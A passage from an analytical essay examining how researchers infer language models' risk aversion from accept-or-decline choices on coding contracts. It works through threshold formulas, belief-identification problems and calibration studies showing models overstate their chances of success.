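4. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, since utility has no natural zero or unit, and solve outwards from there.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 at a wealth of −$1, 0.8 at $0 and 0.75 at $1. At $0 the equation in step 3 becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. At $1 it becomes 0.75 × u(2) + 0.25 × 0 = 1, so u(2) = 1.33. Since u(−1) = −4, the equation at −$1 is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × u(−2) = −4, so u(−2) = −13.3.

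| Wealth | Threshold | Utility | Utility added by the next dollar | Arrow-Pratt coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −$2 | | −13.3 | 9.33 | |
| −$1 | 0.70 | −4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| $0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| $1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| $2 | | 1.33 | | |

Each dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the curve flattens as wealth grows. The values in the last column come from numerical estimates of the curve's slope and curvature, the method Barkan and colleagues used.

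Barkan and colleagues report that a threshold correctly classifies nearly all of each model's decisions, and that every utility curve rises with wealth. On this basis, the abstract on the ICLR conference site describes all the models' decisions as "approximately rational" given the estimates the models report. The researchers attribute the models' poor results to these estimates, which are too optimistic.

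The coefficient was positive for every model at every level of wealth. For most models it was roughly constant at −$2 and above, and lower below −$2. Barkan and colleagues interpret this pattern as a weak form of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice, in which people become risk-seeking after a loss. The pattern is also the reverse of the decreasing risk aversion that Pratt discussed, where an agent becomes less risk-averse as it grows richer.

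Barkan and colleagues did not test the choices against GARP. Accept-or-decline choices always pass the ordinary version, so that test would have been uninformative. Step 2 in effect measures how close a model comes to passing the stricter version, which is based on dominance at a given level of wealth, assuming the model's stated confidence ranks the offers correctly. Unlike the CCEI, the score doesn't reflect how large a mistake is. A model with a threshold of 80% loses as much credit for declining an offer at 81% as for declining one at 100%.

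### The coefficient as a rescaled threshold

Neither of the next two results appears in the paper, but both follow from the equation in step 3. Write d₋ for the utility that the last dollar added, u(w) − u(w − 1), and d₊ for the utility that the next one would add, u(w + 1) − u(w). As for any single offer, the equation rearranges to

d₋ / d₊ = p(w) / (1 − p(w)).

The usual numerical estimate of the slope u′ is the average of the two steps, (d₊ + d₋)/2, and the usual estimate of the bend u″ is their difference, d₊ − d₋. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient is therefore

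−u″/u′ = 2 × (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊) = 2 × (2p(w) − 1).

So here too, with every stake the same size, the coefficient is only a rescaled threshold, and constructing a utility curve first adds no information. Barkan and colleagues computed the whole curve from the thresholds, but they don't specify their numerical approximation. Some approximations might also use the thresholds at neighbouring levels of wealth, but none could use any other information.

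Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, derive the small-stakes approximation given earlier, in which the threshold is 1/2 + A(w) × s/4. Setting the stake s to $1 and solving for A(w) gives the same 2 × (2p − 1). This differs from the exact coefficient for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion because the utility curve bends so sharply that $1 is not a small stake.

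| Threshold | Numerical coefficient, 2(2p − 1) | Exact coefficient, ln[p/(1 − p)] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 4.60 |

The numerical coefficient cannot exceed 2, however cautious the agent is, so it understates the differences between very cautious models. Eeckhoudt and Laeven also show that under rank-dependent utility, the premium for a small risk is the sum of a part due to the bend in the utility curve and a part due to how the agent weights probabilities. Barkan and colleagues' method attributes the whole premium to the utility curve.

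The second result concerns the finding that every curve rises with wealth, which Barkan and colleagues treat as a requirement of rationality. Whenever the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, the rearranged equation makes each step in utility a positive multiple of the one next to it. The step from u(0) to u(1) is 1 by construction, so every other step is also positive and the curve has to rise, whatever the model does.

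For example, suppose an erratic agent's thresholds are 0.2 at −$1, 0.9 at $0 and 0.4 at $1, so that gaining or losing a dollar turns it from extremely cautious to risk seeking. Its utilities from −$2 to $2 are then −11.25, −9, 0, 1 and 2.5. Utility rises with money throughout, so the agent appears to maximise expected utility.

The check can't fail because each threshold is fitted with its own utility number. It could have failed with larger stakes, but Barkan and colleagues offered only $1 contracts. In the example with thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the curve implies that at a wealth of $0 the model would need a success probability of at least 0.91 to accept a contract that would gain or lose it $2. If the model accepted such contracts at 0.75, its choices would contradict the curve.

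### What a good fit to a threshold means

So only one of Barkan and colleagues' two conditions for rationality, adherence to a threshold, is a real test. Its difficulty depends on how often the model accepts contracts.

A model that accepts 95% of its offers at random, regardless of the confidence it states, would still score at least 0.95. A threshold of zero predicts that it will accept everything, which is right 95% of the time, and the method picks the best-fitting threshold after seeing the decisions. A score near 1 is much stronger evidence that a model's decisions follow its stated confidence if the model accepts half its offers, as Sonnet 3.5 did on the later contracts, because ignoring stated confidence would then give a score of only about 0.5. Barkan and colleagues plot acceptance rates by contract number but average adherence over levels of wealth, so it's hard to tell how far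 each model's score exceeds this baseline.

The averaging raises another difficulty. Over the 512 sequences, a model that accepted everything would receive 1,260 of its 4,608 offers at a wealth of $0, but only two at $8, which requires eight successes in a row. A threshold fits two offers perfectly unless the model accepts one and declines the other despite being at least as confident about it. If the average gives every level of wealth the same weight, as the paper's description suggests, very small groups that a threshold easily fits count as much as groups with hundreds of offers. The average would also no longer equal the share of all decisions that the thresholds predict correctly, although Barkan and colleagues equate the two.

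Even a perfect score may leave the threshold uncertain. If a model accepts every offer at 80% or above, declines every offer at 70% or below, and never states a probability in between, its threshold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, which puts the coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2. If it accepts every offer and never states a probability below 75%, the threshold could be anything up to 0.75. The coefficient could then be as high as 1 or it could be negative, so the data don't show whether the model is risk-averse. The paper gives no rule for choosing among thresholds that fit equally well.

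High stated confidence also limits what the method can find. If a model never puts its chances below 50%, it has rated every offer it declines at 50% or better. A threshold that correctly separates the declined offers from the accepted ones must then be at least 0.5, so the coefficient can't be negative. All the models were overconfident, so the method was more likely to find risk aversion in them than risk seeking. A model that acted on lower estimates than it stated would also have looked risk-averse.

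### Wealth and experience

The equation in step 3 allows a model's threshold to depend on its wealth but not on its experience. The two are closely linked in this experiment. A model with −$3 has failed at least three times, and the record of those failures is still in its context. If it then becomes more cautious, that could be because it is poorer or because it has learned something about its abilities.

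The method fits a single threshold to all offers made at a wealth of $0, regardless of contract number. These include all 512 first offers and any later offers made when the model has won and lost equally often. If the model requires 70% confidence at first and 90% after it has seen some failures, the best single threshold is a compromise, and some of the model's sensible decisions count as mistakes. Fitting a threshold for each combination of wealth and contract number would show whether this happened, although some of the groups would be very small.

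Experience may also explain why measured risk aversion is lower when wealth is below −$2. To reach −$4, a model must have accepted and failed at least four contracts. Sequences in which it became choosy after two failures rarely reach that level, so the offers at low wealth come disproportionately from sequences in which it kept accepting. A lower threshold there could reflect this selection rather than the change in attitude after losses that prospect theory describes.

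The method also treats each contract as if it were the last. A model can find out whether it can do a task only by accepting it, and the result may help it decide on later offers. Consider a risk-neutral agent with two contracts ahead of it. It assigns a 50% probability to being skilled at such tasks, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, and a 50% probability to always failing. Its chance of success on the first contract is 40%, so it would lose 20 cents on average by accepting. But a success would show that it is skilled, which would make the second contract worth 60 cents on average. After a failure, it would decline the second contract. Accepting the first is therefore worth −$0.20 + 0.4 × $0.60 = $0.04 overall, so the agent should accept.

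Step 3 ignores the second contract, so an analyst using it would conclude from a 40% threshold that this risk-neutral agent liked risk. With eight contracts left instead of one, the agent would have more reason to experiment. If the models took this into account, the estimates on early contracts would make them look less cautious than they are. The effect may be small, because models that must answer immediately, without reasoning, can hardly work out the value of an experiment. It disappears on the ninth contract, because there are no later contracts where the agent could use what it learns.

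Starting every model at $0 also makes a $1 contract look large relative to the model's wealth. In the July post, Barkan, Black and Sourbut left risk aversion out of their model, explaining in a footnote that a rational agent cares only about expected profit when the stakes are small compared with its total wealth. An agent that imagined itself as a contractor with $10,000 in the bank would therefore have no such reason to require 0.8.

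### The instructions

An obedient model might decline contracts for reasons unrelated to its utility curve. In the system prompt, the general instructions that precede the first offer, Barkan and colleagues told each model to maximise profit and to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". These instructions conflict when the chance of success is 60%, because the contract would earn 20 cents on average but few people would call themselves confident. A risk-neutral model that took "confident" to mean at least 80% would have a threshold of 0.8, and the analysis would assign it a coefficient of 1.2.

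Another instruction could have affected how the models changed over a sequence. The prompt described any earlier failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and told the model to be "more judicious in the future". A message before each new offer repeated the advice to reflect on past results. Sonnet 3.5 grew more selective, but this may only mean that it followed these instructions better than GPT 4.1 did. Running the same contracts with only the instruction to maximise profit would show how much of the measured risk aversion came from the prompt's wording.

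### Trusting the stated confidence

The calculation depends entirely on the percentage the model states. In July, Barkan, Black and Sourbut warned that such estimates might not be faithful and mentioned some evidence of this in their forthcoming paper. By December they were more optimistic. They acknowledged that stated confidence may differ from whatever "true confidence" guides a model's decisions, but argued that stated confidence strongly predicts those decisions and that the decisions are approximately rational given that stated confidence. They say both findings support the view that models report their confidence reliably.

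The second finding adds little to the first because the utility curve was bound to rise. The first is better evidence, at least for models that declined a substantial share of their offers. But the model wrote the percentage immediately before deciding, so it may have chosen a yes or no to match. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reduces this worry somewhat. In that study, four models stated their confidence in a separate step, after seeing the question and their own earlier answer, and it still predicted when they would abstain. Confidence measured from the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers also independently predicted abstention, so the stated figure captured only part of what influenced the decision. But the models were judging answers they had already given, whereas a contractor has to judge its chances in advance.

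In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) avoids self-reports by having models either answer a question or pass it to a simulated teammate. He found that models act on some internal sense of confidence, but only weakly, and that training appears to have made some reluctant to delegate. A similar reluctance to turn down work would make a model in the contract experiment look willing to take risks.

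Barkan and colleagues list further limitations. They had to exclude hidden reasoning, which many agents now use, and they suggest repeating the experiment with tasks too long for a model to solve in its reasoning before it answers. Their own multi-step experiment doesn't address this, because the models only estimated their chances of success and, in several cases, became more overconfident as they worked. The experiment also lacks a human comparison group, which would have been expensive for coding tasks of this length.

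### Later models and higher penalties

The newest models in the contract experiment, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the leading systems. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with a similar structure, though it is not a replication. Ten models could answer or skip exam questions, with one point for a correct answer, nothing for a skipped question and a penalty for a wrong answer. Unlike Barkan and colleagues, Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty, from 0.1 to 100 points. A risk-neutral model should answer when its confidence is above 50% if the penalty is 1 point, 91% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 100.

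The models answered nearly every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. With penalties of 5 or less, most decisions matched what a risk-neutral agent with the same stated confidence would have done. With penalties of 10 or more, far fewer did on the harder exams. The table gives results for three of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled by the penalty.

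| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions matching the risk-neutral rule | Actual score | Score if the rule had decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |

These results show that a model that accepts tasks out of habit can appear to be choosing rationally. When the penalty equals the reward, as in the coding contracts, a model that usually states more than 50% confidence should answer nearly everything, so the habit becomes visible only when the penalty exceeds the reward. A risk-averse model should skip even more questions than a risk-neutral one, so these models' behaviour is hard to reconcile with the positive risk aversion that Barkan and colleagues found in every model they tested.

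The two experiments differ in ways that may explain this. The models taking the exam received no feedback on earlier answers, and they probably have a stronger habit of answering exam questions than of accepting contracts. Instructions alone seem a less likely explanation, because almost nothing changed when Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Barkan and colleagues' instruction to decline was more direct, however. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's decisions may fit its true internal probability better than the probability it states.

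## Why acceptance alone cannot separate caution from misjudged odds

When an agent accepts a contract, an analyst learns only that it considered its chances good enough for the stakes, not what it thought its chances were or how good they had to be. The threshold formula avoids this problem by assuming, as its third premise, that the analyst uses the probabilities the agent acted on. Without those probabilities, every decision leaves two unknowns, the agent's estimate of its chances and its utility curve.

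Suppose an agent is indifferent between accepting and declining a contract that earns it $1 if it succeeds and loses it $1 if it fails. The agent could be risk-neutral and put its chance of success at 0.5. It could also have a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.85 and put its chance at 0.7, or a coefficient of 2.20 and put its chance at 0.9.

Watching the agent respond to hundreds of different tasks doesn't solve the problem, because it may hold a separate belief about each one. Even if the stakes varied from task to task, any risk coefficient fits the whole record if the agent put its chance of success above the corresponding threshold on every task it accepted and below it on every task it declined. Unless the analyst can somehow restrict what the agent might believe, the agent's choices are consistent with any attitude to risk.

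### What subjective expected utility assumes

The standard theory of choice without given probabilities is subjective expected utility, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954. The analyst lists the possible states of the world, and the agent chooses between acts, each of which pays a certain amount in each state. In the coding contract there are two states: either the agent can do the task or it can't. If its choices among acts meet Savage's conditions, the agent behaves as though it were maximising

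μ × u(payoff if it can do the task) + (1 − μ) × u(payoff if it can't).

This is the earlier expected-utility formula, except that μ is the agent's own probability, and the analyst has to infer both μ and u.

Savage separates caution from misjudged odds by assuming that the same utility curve u applies in every state. If an agent can choose between receiving $1 if it can do the task and receiving $1 if it can't, it will choose the payment it thinks is more likely, whatever its attitude to risk, because the dollar is worth the same to it either way. An agent that can only accept or decline a task never gets to make that choice.

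The assumption can also be false. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband has been left paralysed by a neurological disease. She puts his chance of recovery at 10%, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered and she could spend it with him. If it would be worth three times as much, she would be just willing to take a small bet that wins her $3 if he recovers and loses her $1 if he doesn't. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will conclude that she puts his chance at 25%.

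More bets of this kind would not correct him. Her choices depend only on the product of each state's probability and its utility, so the analyst can change the probabilities as he likes and rescale the utilities to compensate. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of Tsakas's paper, points out that this is true even when a utility curve that ignores the state fits all her choices. A curve that fits may still not be her actual utility curve.

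The example comes from an exchange of letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. Savage admitted the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

A coding agent may care about whether its code works as well as about money. Suppose a risk-neutral agent dislikes producing broken code as much as losing $3. Failing a $1 contract is then as bad for it as losing $4, so it accepts only if it thinks its chance of success is at least 0.8. An analyst who knows the agent's beliefs but not this dislike will call it risk-averse. An analyst who assumes it is risk-neutral and cares only about money will conclude that it doubts its own ability.

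Savage's theory also assumes that the agent cannot affect which state occurs. An agent that checks its code more carefully when the penalty is high changes its own chance of success, so its belief about that chance may properly depend on the stakes.

Some theorists have argued that this ambiguity doesn't matter, because any pair of beliefs and utilities that fits the agent's past choices will predict its future choices equally well. Tsakas replies that people often want to know the belief itself. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the answer in her own decisions, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

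With delegated tasks, even the predictions can go wrong when the offer changes. Two agents might both accept $1 contracts only when they state a confidence of at least 80%. One is risk-averse, with a coefficient of ln 4, and believes the confidence it states. The other is risk-neutral, but knows that its chance of success is really about 50% when it says 80%. A principal who offers only $1 contracts can treat them alike. If she raises the stakes to $10 each way, the risk-averse agent will refuse unless it puts its chance of failure below about one in a million, while the risk-neutral agent will still accept at a stated 80%.

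### Two opposite errors

The risk-neutral agent in that example overstates its chances of success but is not misled by the overstatement. Other agents may believe their own exaggerations, and an analyst can then make the opposite mistake. To compare the two cases, let b be the inflated log-odds of success minus the actual log-odds. If b = ln 4, the inflated odds are four times the actual odds, so a chance of 0.2 becomes 0.5, 0.5 becomes 0.8, and 0.8 becomes 0.94.

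Suppose an agent has constant absolute risk aversion with coefficient a, and it gains s dollars if it succeeds at a task and loses s dollars if it fails. It accepts the task when the log-odds of success it acts on are at least a × s.

If the agent acts on sound odds but reports inflated ones, its reported log-odds at the point of indifference are a × s + b. An analyst who relies on the reports divides that figure by s and gets a coefficient of a + b/s.

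If the agent instead acts on the inflated odds, it is indifferent when the actual log-odds plus b equal a × s. An analyst who estimates the agent's chances from its success rate finds a threshold at log-odds of a × s − b and infers a coefficient of a − b/s.

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to a risk-neutral agent, with b = ln 4 and $1 stakes.

| Odds the agent acts on | Odds the analyst uses | Coefficient he infers | Apparent threshold | Apparent coefficient |
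| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Actual success rates | a | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sound | Inflated reports | a + b/s | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Inflated | Inflated reports | a | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inflated | Actual success rates | a − b/s | 0.2 | −1.39 |

The same attitude to risk can therefore look like strong aversion or a strong taste for gambling. The analyst can measure b by comparing the agent's reports with its results, but this doesn't show which row applies. Using the reports is right only if the agent believes its own exaggerations.

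An agent may also partly discount the odds it reports. If the log-odds it acts on lie between the actual and reported ones, the true coefficient lies between the values the analyst calculates from each. These two values differ by b/s, which is 1.39 per dollar in the example. The gap would be 13.9 at 10-cent stakes and 0.14 at $10 stakes.

Preferences can shift the log-odds too. A disappointment-averse agent with β = 3 and a straight utility curve behaves like a risk-neutral agent that mistakes a chance of 0.5 for 0.2 and underrates its other chances by the same shift in log-odds. Both require an actual chance of 0.8 at any stake, so changing the stakes would not distinguish them. A principal could improve the mistaken agent's decisions by showing it its record, but this would not change the cautious agent's decisions, because that agent already knows its chances.

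### Two explanations of Claude Sonnet 3.5

Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptances fell further than its stated confidence, and Barkan and colleagues inferred high risk aversion from the size of the difference. The model may instead have stopped acting on the confidence it stated.

Suppose a model states its confidence in each $1 contract as 90%, 85%, 75% or 70%, with a quarter of the contracts at each level, and never changes these figures. At first it accepts every contract. After several failures it accepts only those at 90% or 85%.

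Two explanations fit every answer the model gives. If it acts on the figures it states, it has become more risk-averse, and its coefficient has risen from at most 0.85 to between 1.10 and 1.73. But it may have been risk-neutral throughout and learned that its figures are too high. If it now divides its stated odds by four, the four figures become 69%, 59%, 43% and 37%, and it accepts the two above 50%.

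The prompt's warning about overconfidence favours the idea that Sonnet 3.5 discounted its estimates, because the warning is a reason to trust them less but not to value a dollar differently. But it isn't obvious why the model would correct for overconfidence in its decision and not in the estimate it gave just before.

Sonnet 3.5's profits could narrow the possible explanations. If its odds had been well calibrated and it had required a 0.8 chance of success, at least 80% of the contracts it accepted would have succeeded. By accepting half its offers, it would have earned at least 30 cents per offer. Lower profits would rule out that combination of well-calibrated odds and strong caution. But profits could not distinguish a cautious model that overestimates its odds from a risk-neutral one with well-calibrated odds, since the two could accept the same contracts and earn the same money.

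GPT 4.1's apparent risk attitude depends on which probabilities are used to judge its choices. It kept taking hopeless contracts and barely broke even, so given its actual chances it looks reckless or indifferent to the odds. Barkan and colleagues used its stated confidence instead, and by that measure it looks risk-averse.

### Violations that the analyst creates

Using the wrong probabilities can also make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent accepts any $1 contract on which it puts its chance of success at 0.6 or more. It puts its chance at 0.7 on one task and 0.5 on another, so it accepts the first and declines the second. Its actual chances are 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. An analyst who uses the actual chances would see the agent take the worse offer and decline the better one at the same stakes. That violates the version of GARP that accounts for dominance,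 even though the agent followed its rule.

False violations come from poor discrimination, where the agent misjudges which tasks are harder. Overconfidence alone doesn't produce them. If the agent overrates every task by the same amount in log-odds, its ranking of the tasks doesn't change, and a single threshold still divides the accepted offers from the declined ones. The analyst then finds no violation but gets the wrong coefficient.

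An agent can apply one threshold to its own beliefs without exception and still look inconsistent to an analyst who uses its actual chances of success. Suppose the agent can solve half of the problems it is offered, and it accepts 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The best threshold the analyst can find then classifies only 70% of its decisions correctly. If he picks one solvable and one unsolvable problem at random, there is a 9% chance that the agent declined the solvable one and accepted the other. From these figures, the analyst might conclude that the agent has no stable preferences and give up on measuring its attitude to risk.

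### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists face this difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The learning program uses a behavioural model, a rule that connects an agent's goals to its actions, to work backwards from the actions to a reward function, which gives a value to each possible outcome. Under the usual models, the agent either always does what it judges best or usually does but makes random mistakes.

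In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation. Their simulated agents walk across a grid to a place to eat. In one case, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café when a shorter one would lead past a doughnut shop. It may be avoiding temptation or, if a noodle shop is closed that day, it may have set out for noodles without knowing about the closure. Evans and colleagues start with a range of possible preferences, beliefs and biases, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how well each combination explains the route. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, the best explanation is that it likes noodles a lot. If it didn't think the shop was open, the route is equally likely however much it likes noodles.

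Evans and colleagues conclude that a few actions are often not enough to determine what an agent prefers. Observing more trips can help. One simulated agent ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that doesn't include temptation implies that the agent prefers doughnuts. Their model includes temptation and gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because the doughnut trips are consistent with giving in when a treat is close by.

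The method has less information when an agent only accepts or declines tasks. It would still assign a probability to each combination of belief and risk aversion. But if several combinations predict the agent's choices equally well, their relative probabilities would remain what the analyst assumed at the start.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that some standard behavioural models used to infer rewards can tolerate a wrong assumption about how random the agent's choices are. None can guarantee the right reward function if the inference uses the wrong probabilities for what each action leads to. For a delegated task, the agent's chance of success is one of those probabilities. Skalse and Abate suggested that slightly wrong probabilities would presumably give a slightly wrong reward function.

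Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), showed that there is no such guarantee. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the program's probabilities are even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the reward function it infers will be within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one.

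Suppose an agent can accept or decline a contract. One reward function gives 1 for success and −1 for failure, and another gives −250 for success and 250 for failure. If the chance of success is 0.5, the expected value of accepting is zero under both, so the agent's behaviour can't distinguish them. At 0.51, it is 0.02 under the first and −5 under the second, so the agent should accept under the first and decline under the second.

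Analysts would not consider the second of these functions for a coding contract, because they assume that the agent prefers winning a dollar to losing one. With that assumption and a constant coefficient, mistaking a chance of 0.51 for 0.5 changes the estimate by only 0.04 at $1 stakes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their results describe the worst case, and that excluding some reward functions in advance may avoid it. For a contract experiment, b/s is therefore a better guide to the size of the error than the theorem. An error of ln 4 in the log-odds would still make a neutral agent look very cautious.

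Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Two agents that are nearly indifferent between their options can behave almost identically even if their preferences are opposite. With contracts, this happens when the stake is very small. If the agent stands to win or lose 10 cents, coefficients of 1.39 and −1.39 give thresholds of 0.53 and 0.47, so the analyst has to measure the threshold to within about three percentage points to tell whether the agent is averse to risk at all.

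A program might be able to learn the agent's errors and goals together, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to do this. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program looking for the simplest joint explanation of a single set of behaviour will always have absurd solutions available. For instance, an agent that always does what is best for it behaves exactly like one with the opposite goals that always does what is worst for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model first and the reward afterwards, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Lawrence Chan and colleagues had more encouraging results when they tested several models from psychology. A wrong behavioural model could still cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the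 model became more accurate.

### What could restore identification

Subjective expected utility can be tested even when the agent's beliefs are unknown, provided the agent makes several choices about the same event. Echenique describes a test that Larry Epstein published in 2000. Suppose that security A pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and B pays $1 if it doesn't. At prices of $2 for A and $1 for B, an agent spends $10 on four units of A and two of B. It could have swapped the quantities and paid only $8, so it must think rain is the likelier outcome. At prices of $1 for A and $2 for B, it spends $28 on eight units of A and ten of B, when swapping them would have cost $26. This implies that it thinks rain is the less likely outcome, which contradicts its first choice.

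These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent couldn't have afforded the larger bundle at the first prices. But if a dollar is worth the same to the agent in either weather, no fixed belief about the weather explains both purchases. The equivalent for an AI agent would be several offers on the same task. Skalse and Abate cite a similar finding from inverse reinforcement learning by Haoyang Cao and colleagues, who showed that observing an agent in more than one environment can reduce ambiguity about its reward function.

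The analyst can also assume that the agent's beliefs about different tasks are related. If the log-odds it acts on differ from the ones it reports by the same amount b on every task, offers at two different stakes are enough to separate b from the coefficient a, because b/s shrinks as the stake s grows while a stays constant. But if the agent trusted its estimates less at higher stakes, and lowered its log-odds by an amount proportional to the stake, it would look exactly like an agent with a higher a.

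Tsakas's solution is to ask the paralysed man's wife about a different event. She learns that he is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which he got, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. The analyst can therefore use ordinary methods to find out how likely she would think it is that he got the placebo if he recovered, and if he didn't.

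Suppose she answers that the chance he got the placebo is 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't. She knows that the overall chance of the placebo is 50%, so her answers are consistent only if she gives her husband a 25% chance of recovery in the trial. The chance that he recovers and got the placebo is then 20% of 25%, or 5%. Since half of all patients get the placebo, she must think his chance of recovery without the drug is 5/50, or 10%, which her bets on his recovery could not reveal.

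In a version without a drug trial, a doctor has predicted that the husband will recover, but there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are random. A coding agent could get a similar forecast from a code reviewer who might be guessing. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) notes that no solution to the identification problem has become standard, largely because most require complicated data. Tsakas's solution needs only bets, but it assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, to recover the agent's original belief, the analyst also needs data on how it updates.

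## Whether agents act on the confidence they state

Tsakas recovers a person's belief from bets on a second event. Researchers who study language models usually just ask the model how likely it is to succeed, and treat the answer as the probability behind its decisions. The experiments below show large gaps between stated confidence and the actual success probability, so an analyst has to know which one the agent's decisions follow before putting either into the threshold formula.

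### Overconfidence and discrimination

An agent can misjudge its chances in two ways. It is overconfident if its average stated confidence exceeds its success rate. It discriminates poorly if it is no more confident about tasks it completes than about tasks it fails. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that the agent stated higher confidence for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

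Suppose an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks. If it states 30% for every task, it isn't overconfident, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. If it states 95% for the 30 tasks it will complete and 90% for the other 70, it overstates its success rate by more than 60 points, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. A principal who knew this pattern could use the second agent's estimates to pick out the tasks it will complete, which the first agent's identical estimates don't allow.

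In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of solving each BigCodeBench problem before trying it. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very costly mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones and no better at making this distinction. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability, and the ability to make the distinction appeared to improve.

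Those problems were short enough for a model to answer in one reply. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that require changing 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the repairs. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the repair would succeed. It could read the code but not run it. In some runs it saw only the task, and in others it reviewed the finished repair. In a variant of the review, it was prompted to look for bugs first.

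| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after a plain review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a plain review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

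All the estimates were poor at distinguishing successes from failures. For all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better at this than those made after a plain review, even though the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, and just 22 successes for Gemini, none of these differences is statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimate was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer found the finished code sensible and estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

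Searching for bugs helped the models in different ways. GPT-5.2-Codex cut its estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so it was less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. The other models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. For GPT-5.2-Codex, statistically rescaling the estimates from the plain reviews removed far more of the overconfidence than searching for bugs did. But rescaling can't make a model better at telling successes from failures, and most of the rescaled estimates would lie near 35%, so they would be little help in choosing tasks.

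Asking another model for a second opinion does not fix the overconfidence either. Before the work, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a repair was more likely than not to succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets of repairs.

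An agent decides whether to accept a task before starting it, so its early estimates matter most for inferring its attitude to risk. If each model's average error applies equally to every task in log-odds, which is a rough approximation, the gap b between stated and actual chances of success is about 1.5 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and nearly 6 for Gemini 3 Pro. With $1 stakes, an analyst who used stated confidence instead of success rates would calculate a coefficient of risk aversion that is higher by the same amounts. Even the smallest gap is larger than the difference in this coefficient between a risk-neutral agent and one that requires a 0.8 chance of success.

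### Estimates made during the work

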